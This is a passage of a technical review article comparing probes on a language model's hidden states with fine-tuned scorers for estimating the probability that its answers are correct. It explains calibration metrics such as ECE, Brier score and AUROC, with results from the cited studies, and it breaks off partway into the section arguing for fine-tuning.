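# Estimating a language model's uncertainty: probing its hidden states versus fine-tuning it

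## What is being estimated, and where it can be read

A large language model is a neural network that generates text in small pieces called tokens, drawing each one from a probability distribution it computes from all the text so far. People ask these models medical, legal and scientific questions, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Uncertainty estimation methods give each answer an estimated probability of being right. A program that uses the model can then withhold a doubtful answer or use more computation on it.

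Researchers train estimators of a language model's uncertainty in two main ways. They can leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, on the internal numbers the model computes while answering. Or they can fine-tune the model or a copy of it, which means training it further, to produce the estimate itself. Some researchers think both methods are largely unnecessary because the model's ordinary outputs already contain most of the available information about its uncertainty. "Uncertainty" can mean several different quantities in this debate, so it helps to specify first which one is being estimated.

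### One question and one answer

Suppose someone asks a language model, called the generator here, for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney", which is wrong. P(correct) is the estimated probability that this answer to this question is right. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the probability has to be interpreted over many answers. If an estimator scores a thousand answers at 0.7, about seven hundred of them should be right. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, treat the task as binary classification. They collect a generator's answers, grade each one as correct or incorrect, and train on the grades.

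The grading rule is part of the definition of P(correct). For example, a strict string comparison marks "the FBI" wrong when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*). In their survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) complain that papers often leave this rule implicit and then compare results across different rules. They also distinguish uncertainty from confidence, though much of the literature uses the words interchangeably. They define uncertainty as how dispersed the model's predictions are, which has no answer key. P(correct) is confidence in their sense, a prediction that the answer is correct, which can be checked against an answer key.

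The probability that the generator gave to the words it wrote is a flawed estimate of P(correct), because it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about phrasing. If the generator puts 0.9 of its probability on Canberra, split evenly over "Canberra", "It is Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", each string gets only 0.3. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". It avoids the problem by listing lettered options, so that each answer is a single token, and in that format the largest models tested were well calibrated. The probability of a free-form answer also depends on its length, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Kapoor's group found that on multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen option was a better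 guide to correctness in more capable models. On open-ended versions of the same questions, perplexity (a length-adjusted sequence probability) generally failed to predict correctness.

Sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning removes the wording problem and leaves the spread of the generator's answers, such as eight samples for Canberra and two for Sydney. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which haven't yet been trained to be assistants, are remarkably well calibrated over meanings. But a generator can also give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that fifteen further samples all repeat in substance. A detector based on the spread of answers gives such errors its safest score because the samples all agree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors,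 and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites the resulting figures for semantic entropy, a standard measure of that spread. Its AUROC (a ranking score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.88 on errors where the samples disagreed and 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

Althoubi's own experiment suggests that reasoning makes this worse. It compared Qwen3 models with and without a written chain of reasoning, using the same weights. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the total number of matching wrong answers did not necessarily grow.

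Difficulty is a property of the question. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, define a generator's expected success rate on a question $q$ as the share of its sampled answers that are right:

$$s(q)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid q)\,\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is correct}]$$

where $\pi(a\mid q)$ is the probability that the generator gives answer $a$. A generator that says Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40% has a success rate of 0.6 on the question, while an ideal estimator would give 1 to the answer "Canberra" and 0 to the answer "Sydney". Kadavath's group use two names for the two targets: P(IK), for "I know", belongs to the question, and P(True) to a specific answer.

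A question's difficulty for people differs from its difficulty for the model. Lugoloobi's group had difficulty scores for about 4,000 competition problems, derived from secondary-school students' results. Linear probes on the model's hidden states, taken before it had written anything, predicted the human scores with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. An estimator could therefore do passably well by recognising questions that are hard in general. Kadavath and colleagues raise this worry about their own P(IK) classifier.

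### From text to hidden states to tokens

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits the input into tokens and looks up a vector of numbers for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward network processes the result, and both add their output to the token's vector. The hidden state is this vector at a given token after a given block. Interpretability researchers also call it the residual stream state, as in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). In a model with 32 blocks and vectors of length 4,096, the hidden states for each token contain about 131,000 numbers in total.

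After the last block, a matrix $W_U$ converts the final hidden state $h$ into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z=W_U h,\qquad p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

(This description omits a normalisation step before $W_U$.) A decoding rule picks a token, such as the most probable one, and appends it to the text. The computation then runs again for the next token.

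Each step after the hidden state can only lose information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show this for one-word answers. If the choice is between YES and NO, everything depends on the logit margin

$$m=z_{\text{YES}}-z_{\text{NO}}=u^{\top}h$$

where $u$ is the difference between the two tokens' rows in $W_U$. Thousands of numbers become one number, and its sign becomes the answer. They gave a 0.6-billion-parameter model 1,200 candidate conclusions to check, half of them valid, and it answered YES to every one. The answers alone carried no information. The margin still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, because it was larger for the valid ones even though it was always positive. A probe on the hidden states reached 0.964.

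An estimator can take its signal from four places along this chain.

| Place | Signal | How it becomes an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | The vector at a chosen layer and token, or an average over tokens | A probe trained on graded answers |
| Token probabilities | Log-probabilities of the written tokens; the logit margin between "true" and "false" when a prompt asks for a verdict | A formula, sometimes with a fitted correction |
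| Written text | A stated probability, such as "Confidence: 90%" | The number itself |
| Repeated samples | How often the answers agree in meaning | A count or an entropy |

The table is simplified. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 kinds of feature, including attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Providers of closed models do not give access to hidden states.

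Hidden states contain more information than the model's output, but that doesn't make uncertainty easier to estimate from them. A probe needs graded answers to find the relevant direction among thousands of dimensions, whereas a stated probability needs no training data.

The position in the text where a probe reads the hidden state matters as much as the layer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trains probes on the hidden state after the question and before the first token of the answer. A probe at that point can predict whether the model will answer correctly, but it cannot judge a particular answer, such as "Canberra" or "Sydney", because the model has not written one yet. In *HARISSA* (2026), a system for running models on local devices, the probe's AUROC on medical exam questions rose from 0.63 before the answer to 0.83 after it. On BBH,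 a reasoning benchmark, it rose from 0.81 to 0.92.

### What fine-tuning and LoRA change

A probe takes a model's hidden states as input and does not change how the model computes its output. Fine-tuning changes the weight matrices inside the model's blocks, which changes the hidden states and the logits and tokens computed from them.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which for a large model means storing another full-sized model for each task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual cheaper route. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and learn a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

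$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than both $d$ and $k$. The layer maps an input $x$ to $W_0x+BAx$, though in practice a constant scales the second term. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so $BAx$ is zero at first and training starts from the original model.

Low-rank adaptation trains $r(d+k)$ parameters for each $d \times k$ matrix, where $r$ is the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8. For a square matrix of that width, this means training 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%.

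LoRA freezes the weights $W_0$ but adds $BAx$ to the layer's output, so the hidden states still change. A probe on a frozen model adds nothing to the generator's computation. LoRA's change can be reversed by subtracting $BA$, which restores $W_0$. One stored copy of a model can therefore write answers with the adapter off and score them with the adapter on.

### Measuring the estimates

Take $N$ answers, with estimates $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and outcomes $y_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An estimator is perfectly calibrated if, among the answers that it scores at $p$, a share $p$ is right, for every value of $p$. No finite sample can verify this exactly. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the expected calibration error, or ECE, which sorts the estimates into bins and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

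$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath's group uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the estimates:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

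If the true chance of a right answer is $q$, the expected Brier score for an estimate $p$ is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which is lowest at $p=q$. The Brier score can therefore serve as a training target, because minimizing it rewards honest estimates.

AUROC measures ranking. Draw one right answer $i$ and one wrong answer $j$ at random; then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(p_i>p_j)+\tfrac12\Pr(p_i=p_j)$$

An example with ten answers, five of them right, shows how the measures can differ. Estimators A and B both give high scores to answers 1–5, of which four are right, and low scores to answers 6–10, of which one is right. B's scores are far closer to 0 and 1 than A's. Estimator C gives every answer 0.5.

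| | Right | A | B | B with T = 3 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1–5 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.985 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answers 6–10 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.16 | 0.194 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Pairing each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones gives 25 pairs. Under both A and B, the right answer scores higher in 16 pairs, ties in 8 and scores lower in 1. Counting each tie as half gives (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. A's estimates match the observed frequencies exactly, while B's are off by 0.185 in both groups.

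The fourth column applies temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction. It converts each estimate to a logit, $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, divides by a temperature $T$, and converts back with the logistic function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. B's 0.985 has a logit of about 4.18. Dividing by $T=3$ gives 1.39, which converts back to 0.80. In practice, researchers fit $T$ on held-out graded examples. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one of Guo's image classifiers from 16.5% to 1.3%.

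Temperature scaling did not change B's ranking. As $T$ grows, the wrong answer's confidence of 0.985 and the right answer's 0.015 move closer together, but their order stays the same. Temperature scaling cannot help C either, because a logit of zero stays zero at any temperature, yet C's ECE is perfect. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) notes the general way to get a perfect ECE, which is to report the overall accuracy as the confidence on every example.

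Temperature scaling also doesn't repair every kind of miscalibration. It can move estimates towards 0.5 or away from it, but not across it. The model that answered YES 1,200 times needed its estimates shifted, which Platt scaling allows by fitting $\sigma(az+b)$ instead of $\sigma(z/T)$. Villuri and colleagues raised that model's accuracy from 50% to 81% by moving only the threshold.

Calibration is easier to fix afterwards than ranking, provided that the held-out examples resemble the cases in use. Poor ranking requires a better signal. An ECE comparison is therefore fair only if both estimators had the same chance to be rescaled.

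### Probe, separate scorer, retrained generator

The simplest probe computes $\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$ from a hidden state $h$, with only $w$ and $b$ trained. Kapoor's group use a small neural network on the last layer, and Sarfati's group also pool the hidden states of many tokens before the final step. The probe does not change the generator's answers.

"Fine-tuning for uncertainty" can refer to two procedures with quite different consequences. One produces a separate scorer, a fine-tuned copy of a model that takes a question and a finished answer and returns P(correct), while the original model still writes the answers. Kapoor and colleagues build two versions of the scorer with LoRA. The first puts a small classifier on top of the adapted hidden states. The second uses a prompt to ask whether the answer is correct and computes the estimate from the probabilities of the tokens for yes and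 no. A scorer can also judge answers from a model it wasn't copied from. The prompts in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) include another model's name, the question it was given and its response. Scoring requires a second pass over the text, through weights that differ from the generator's.

The other procedure trains the model that writes the answers, producing a retrained generator. Sarfati and colleagues describe two methods that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. RLCR adds a Brier-score term to the reward for a right answer, and the model learns to write a probability next to each answer. DCPO optimises the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately, because its designers found that accuracy and calibration required conflicting changes to the weights. A single model then produces both the answers and the confidence estimates,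 but its answers may change, for better or worse. Grades collected before training therefore describe answers that the model may no longer give. An evaluation of a retrained generator has to report accuracy as well as ECE, whereas a probe and a separate scorer can be compared on one fixed set of answers.

Some systems combine these types. *HARISSA* fine-tunes the generator so that its hidden states better predict whether its answers are correct, then applies a probe to those states. The fine-tuning barely changes the answers.

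Researchers have taken three positions on these options. Sarfati's group argue for probing. They say a small classifier on frozen weights gives better-calibrated estimates than the probabilities a model states in its text. Kapoor's group argue for fine-tuning. They say frozen hidden states are typically too weak for open-ended questions, and that about a thousand graded answers are enough to train a better estimator with LoRA. Villuri's group argue that most of what probes find is already in the output logits, where a one-parameter correction can often recover it.

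## The case for probing and leaving the weights alone

The argument for probing is that a model's hidden states already contain evidence about whether its answer is right, and that a small classifier can extract it without changing the model's weights. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect such evidence. Language models learn to predict what comes next in a text, which depends partly on whether the last sentence was true. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to move on to the other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well probably represents the difference somewhere.

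One proposed explanation for why such a model writes false sentences is that it commits to one token at a time. Pluto used to be the smallest planet, so "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural way to begin a sentence, but few true sentences start that way. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet", which made the sentence false. If this explanation is right, the hidden states may show signs of an error only after the model has written the words that led to it.

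Probing also keeps a developer's pre-release tests valid, because it doesn't change the weights that were tested. Azaria and Mitchell chose not to fine-tune partly because fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks. A separate scorer avoids that risk too, so the case for probing over a scorer depends on how good the probe's estimates are, how small it is and how little compute it needs.

### Training a probe

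Training a probe starts with questions whose answers are known, often a few thousand. The generator answers each one, and a grader marks the answer $y_i=1$ if it is right and $y_i=0$ if it is wrong. The probe can only learn to tell the two apart if some of the answers are wrong. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, argue that wrong answers are becoming hard to collect, because strong models get most of the available questions right. They trained probes on easy questions that their models answered with over 90% accuracy, then tested them on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Llama-3.1-8B got only 25% of these right, and its probe had an ECE of 0.55.

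Their most reliable remedy was to collect the training data with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, so that the model made more mistakes on the easy questions. They then applied the resulting probe to the intact model. The probe's ECE on GPQA was 0.18, but its AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.62.

The next step is to store a hidden state $h_i$ for each answer, taken from one layer and one token. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. Logistic regression turns it into the probability $p_i=\sigma(w^{\top}h_i+b)$. Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss, usually with a penalty on large weights:

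$$\mathcal{L}(w,b)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

An estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes dominate the loss. Like the Brier score, cross-entropy is lowest on average when the estimate equals the true probability. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, matters because a hidden state has so many dimensions. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 weights, a linear probe can almost always fit the training grades perfectly, even if they are shuffled at random. Azaria and Mitchell checked for this kind of memorisation in their classifier, a small neural network. It reached 86% training accuracy on the real labels and 62.5% on shuffled ones, so it was mostly using real structure in the data.

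Nobody knows in advance which layer is best, so researchers train one probe per layer and compare them on held-out data. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, keeps the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set. The choice can matter a good deal. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers at five depths in two 32-layer models to separate true statements from false ones, and got these average accuracies:

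| Layer | OPT-6.7b | LLaMA2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65% | 83% |
| 20 | 71% | 81% |
| 24 | 69% | 76% |
| 28 | 65% | 73% |
| Last | 64% | 71% |

They attribute the last layer's weak performance to its main role, which is choosing the next token. But the best layer also depends on the data. When they tested the OPT classifiers on sentences that OPT had written, layer 28 did best, and they said they had no good guess as to why. The final test of the chosen layer needs fresh examples, because the best of 32 layers on any one set of questions will look somewhat better than it is.

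The last step is to calibrate the probe, again on held-out answers. The OPT experiment shows why this may be necessary. About 49% of the sentences OPT had written were true, but the classifiers labelled roughly 70% of them as true. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off, which for layer 28 was 0.88 instead of 0.5. Accuracy was 64% on all the sentences with the old cut-off, and 71% on the remaining 70% with the new one. Moving the cut-off corrects only the yes-or-no decisions, while Platt scaling, fitted to the same examples, would also correct the probabilities.

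### Which tokens to read

A probe that reads the hidden state before the answer lets the system decline a question or pass it to a stronger model when confidence is low, without first generating an answer. A probe that reads the hidden state after the answer has more information. Hager and colleagues trained both kinds on the same easy questions and tested them with three models on three datasets. The probe used after the answer had a higher AUROC in all nine cases. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the AUROC was 0.56 before the answer and 0.74 after it.

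Better ranking didn't always mean better probabilities. For Microsoft's Phi-4 on MMLU-Pro, the later reading raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.68 but also raised ECE from 0.11 to 0.26. Without recalibration, anyone using the probe's output as a probability would have been better off with the earlier probe.

A single token may be a poor summary of a long answer. The last token can be a full stop, and its hidden state may have more to do with punctuation than with a date forty words earlier. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all $T$ tokens in the answer and gives the probe the result:

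$$\bar h=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t$$

This includes the date, but dilutes it. If the date takes up three tokens out of a hundred, it contributes 3% of the average. Attention pooling replaces the equal weights with learned ones:

$$\bar h=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t h_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{v^{\top}h_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}e^{v^{\top}h_s}}$$

The vector $v$ is trained together with the probe, and the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. Tokens whose hidden states point in the direction of $v$ get more weight, so the probe can learn to concentrate on certain tokens, such as names and numbers. If $v$ is zero, all the weights are equal and the result is mean pooling again. These weights are part of the probe and separate from the generator's attention heads. Learning $v$ makes the probe more flexible but adds a few thousand parameters to fit to the same graded answers.

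Papers do not always describe these choices accurately. For example, *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes Azaria and Mitchell's method as averaging over all tokens, but their method uses only the final token. Srey and colleagues compare these choices systematically.

### From P(IK) to semantic entropy probes

In July 2022, Kadavath and colleagues published the P(IK) classifier. They added a small output layer, or head, that read the last token of the question, and fine-tuned the entire model along with it. Later papers often trace uncertainty probes back to this classifier, and Hager's group call it a linear probe. But because the model's weights changed during training, the results don't show what a classifier can extract from frozen weights, and they are at least as much evidence for fine-tuning as for probing.

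The labelling method in "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" suits probes as well as it suits fine-tuning. The model answered each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the classifier learned to predict the model's success rate. On held-out trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.86 and was very well calibrated. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict a passage's last word, a classifier trained only on trivia reached 0.61, compared with 0.85 for one also trained on LAMBADA.

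The classifier's estimates reflected what the model knew, and not just how hard the question was, but apparently only a little. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model had a P(IK) of 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%, although the classifier had never seen source material in training. A comparison of two 12-billion-parameter models, trained on different text, gave weaker evidence. On questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 0.46 and the second model's was 0.41. On questions that only the second model got right, its average was higher by about the same amount.

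In a paper first posted in April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell left the weights alone. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. For each topic, they trained a classifier on the other five and tested it on that one, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. With the best layer, the classifier was right 71% of the time for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. The same kind of classifier was right only 54% of the time when it used text representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which suggests that the signal did not come from the wording alone. OPT was also right 54% of the time when it was shown a few labelled examples and asked directly.

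However, most of these statements came from tables of facts, and judging them differs somewhat from estimating P(correct) for a model's own answers. The 245 sentences that OPT wrote itself are a closer match, and the best AUROC on them was 0.76. GPT-4, given only the text of those sentences, classified 84% of them correctly, compared with 71% for the best classifier on OPT's hidden states. If a much stronger model is available to check the answers, its knowledge may be more useful than access to the weaker model's hidden states.

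All of these methods need graded answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, found a way to do without them. They trained the probe to predict how much the model's answers would vary if it answered the same question many times. For each training question, they stored a hidden state from one ordinary answer, then sampled ten more answers and grouped them by meaning. If a share $p_k$ of the samples falls in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

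$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Eight samples for Canberra and two for Sydney give a semantic entropy of 0.50, and ten for Canberra give 0. Kossen's group divided the scores into high and low at the cutoff that made the scores on each side as uniform as possible, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which side a question fell on. The probe needs the ten samples only in training, since after that it takes one hidden state as input.

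The probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, and did only slightly worse when they read the hidden state before the answer. To check that the probes were not just reacting to the topic, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too. Some of the highest scores were less meaningful because they came from BioASQ, a dataset that mixes yes-or-no questions with open ones. Kossen's group suspect that the probe did well there partly by telling the two apart.

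Semantic entropy probes predicted correctness about as well as probes trained on graded answers when the test questions came from the training datasets. Depending on the model, their average AUROC was between 2 points lower and 3 points higher. On datasets left out of training, it was 2 to 10 points higher. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's hidden states should reflect disagreement among its samples more directly than facts about the world, because that disagreement is a property of the model itself. They also suggest that probes trained on grades may learn shortcuts, such as recognizing a subject area where accuracy is low. Semantic entropy probes still did worse than drawing the ten samples and measuring the entropy directly. Like that method, they probably also miss errors that the model repeats in every sample.

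Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, changed the training target to address part of this. They turned the groups of sampled answers into a multiple-choice question, added "None of the above", and used the probability the model gave its original answer as the target. A probe trained on this target, which again requires no correctness labels, did as well as one trained on graded answers when tested on familiar data, and substantially better on unfamiliar data.

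### Probes on LLM judges

Most of this work used short factual questions. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on judging, which involves much more reasoning. Developers increasingly use language models as judges. The judge is given a question and two candidate responses, writes out its reasoning, and picks the better response. Developers use these verdicts in training and in deciding which model to release, so it is useful to know which verdicts are doubtful.

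Their probe is a single linear layer on the hidden state of the judge's last token, taken from around the middle of the network in most of the models. They trained it on 4,000 verdicts, half on questions with an objectively right answer and half on human preferences, and minimised the Brier score instead of cross-entropy. They also prompted the judges to voice any doubts while reasoning, so that the probe could pick up on hedging in the text. The alternatives were the judge's stated confidence and the level of agreement among ten sampled verdicts. Averaging their ECE results over six judges, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, gives:

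| Test set | Stated confidence | Majority of ten | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, same source as training | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Preference, same source as training | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| JudgeBench, new | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| RewardBench, new | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The probe needs one verdict and the sampling methods need ten, which explains the roughly tenfold reduction in computation that Radharapu and colleagues report. The probe has no such advantage over stated confidence, which also needs only one verdict.

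RewardBench is the exception, probably because it is easy. The judges were right about 86% of the time there, compared with 58% to 79% on the various parts of the training source. A probe trained on harder cases gives estimates that are too low, while a judge that is always very confident looks well calibrated. Radharapu's group consider these low estimates desirable where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. They may be right, but an estimate of 70% for verdicts that are right 90% of the time is still miscalibrated and would send many good verdicts to human reviewers.

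The comparison may also have favored the probe, which learned from 4,000 graded verdicts. Radharapu and colleagues tuned the prompts and sampling settings of the other methods, but they don't describe rescaling those methods' scores on the same grades. The probe's advantage is much smaller in AUROC, which ordinary rescaling leaves unchanged. On JudgeBench its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, and it beat stated confidence by more than two points on only one of them. So most of what the probe added was calibration, and a simple correction to the stated confidence might have recovered much of it. The study does show that a linear probe can produce usable probabilities for long reasoning without changing the judge. Sarfati's group have since made a similar case for forecasting, using frozen models from the GLM family.

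### Errors that look like correct recall

A probe can find an error only if the hidden states differ between right and wrong answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that the states hardly differ for an important class of errors. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text. The answer is wrong, but the model retrieves the association in much the same way as it would retrieve a fact.

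Cheang and colleagues collected 12,293 such completions from Llama-3-8B and did the same for a Mistral model. To classify each error, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output changed. If it changed more than it did on average for correct answers, they called the error associated. Otherwise they called it unassociated, meaning roughly a guess. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers, with these AUROCs:

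| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

On this evidence, probes mostly detect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A good overall score can hide this problem because most errors in a typical test set are guesses. Associated errors are concentrated among well-known subjects. They made up 14% of all answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, but only 1% for the least-read subjects. Unassociated errors made up 34% and 94%, respectively. People presumably ask about famous subjects more often, so associated errors could be a larger share of the mistakes they see than they are in a test set.

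Other methods also struggle to detect associated errors, and some do worse than probing. The probability of the answer was no better than chance on these errors, and methods based on agreement among samples did poorly too. Fine-tuning did not solve the problem either. When Cheang's group trained Llama to decline questions, it declined 82% of those that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones. They did not test a fine-tuned scorer that outputs a probability, which might do better. The last-token probe was the best detector they tried in both models. It used the final layer, which was the weakest in Azaria and Mitchell's comparison, so a probe on a middle layer might score above 0.69.

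But I would not expect it to close the gap if the model learned a false belief in training, because nothing inside the model then marks the answer as wrong. Cheang and colleagues recommend outside help for these cases, such as looking the answer up. Their results come from short factual completions, so it is unclear how far they apply to long answers or to reasoning, where an error might leave other traces.

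### Separate features for uncertainty and error

A related objection comes from Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), who used sparse autoencoders in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* These networks rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features drawn from many thousands. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on multiple-choice questions and sorted the answers by whether they were right and whether the model was confident, measured by the entropy of its probabilities over the four options.

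This let them look for each kind of feature separately. Features that were more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones had to do with uncertainty. Features that were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones had to do with error. In Llama, they found 700 features of uncertainty alone, 255 of error alone, and 102 that were mixed, meaning that they passed both tests. Then they switched features off to see what happened:

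- Switching off a single uncertainty feature cut Llama's accuracy by up to 10 points.
- Switching off error features one at a time changed almost nothing, with an average effect on accuracy of 0.03 points.
- Switching off 55 of the mixed features together raised accuracy by 1.1 points and cut the entropy of the answers by 75%.

A probe only needs signals that go along with errors, so it doesn't matter that the error features had no effect on the answers. The more serious problem is that classifiers trained on these features stayed near chance, while three mixed features from layer 18 predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787. By answering only the 53% of questions where this three-feature classifier gave a probability of at least 0.6, Llama could raise its accuracy from 62% to 81%. So a probe can be useful, but it seems to work largely by detecting uncertainty and may miss errors the model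 makes with confidence. This fits with what Cheang's group found.

There are reasons to be careful with the error features in particular. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, and only 7.5% of Llama's error features stayed in that category when they drew the line between confident and uncertain answers at the median. Most of the others became mixed. A probe also reads the whole hidden state, so it can add up many faint signals that look useless one by one. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that no single sparse-autoencoder feature explained more than 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained over 35%. (The comparison is a little uneven, because the features came from layer 6 and the best probe from layer 11.)

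Patel also found that the entropy of Llama's four answer probabilities, which requires no training, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.805, slightly better than the three mixed features. This weakens the case for training a probe, although a probe on the full hidden state, which Patel's results do not include, might have done better. Multiple-choice questions are also the most favourable case for output probabilities.

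## The case for fine-tuning the model to estimate its uncertainty

Pretraining shaped a language model's hidden states to predict the next token, so they contain information about whether an answer is correct only to the extent that it helped with prediction. Azaria and Mitchell gave a reason to expect some of this information to be there, but it may be incomplete, and a small classifier may not be able to use it.

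A probe is also limited to what the model has already computed. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 = 406. The last digits multiply to 28, so the answer must end in 8. But a model that only has to continue the text may never make this check, and a linear probe on one hidden state can't make it afterwards. Fine-tuning changes the computation, so attention heads can learn to compare the answer with the question, and later layers can learn to carry the result to the token where the model outputs its estimate.

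If this is right, probes should do worst when judging an answer requires computation that writing it did not. Probes should do better on multiple-choice questions, because a model has to compare the listed options to pick one.

### Three estimators trained on the same answers

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues tested probing and fine-tuning on six models: Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. They trained on about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 public datasets, which covered school science, reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics, and set aside another 2,000 answers for temperature scaling. They compared their last-layer probe (Probe) with two scorers that used rank-8 adapters, one with a classifier on top (LoRA) and one that answers a prompt (LoRA + Prompt).

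Comparing Probe with LoRA isolates the effect of changing the hidden states. Comparing LoRA with LoRA + Prompt shows whether putting the task into words also helps.

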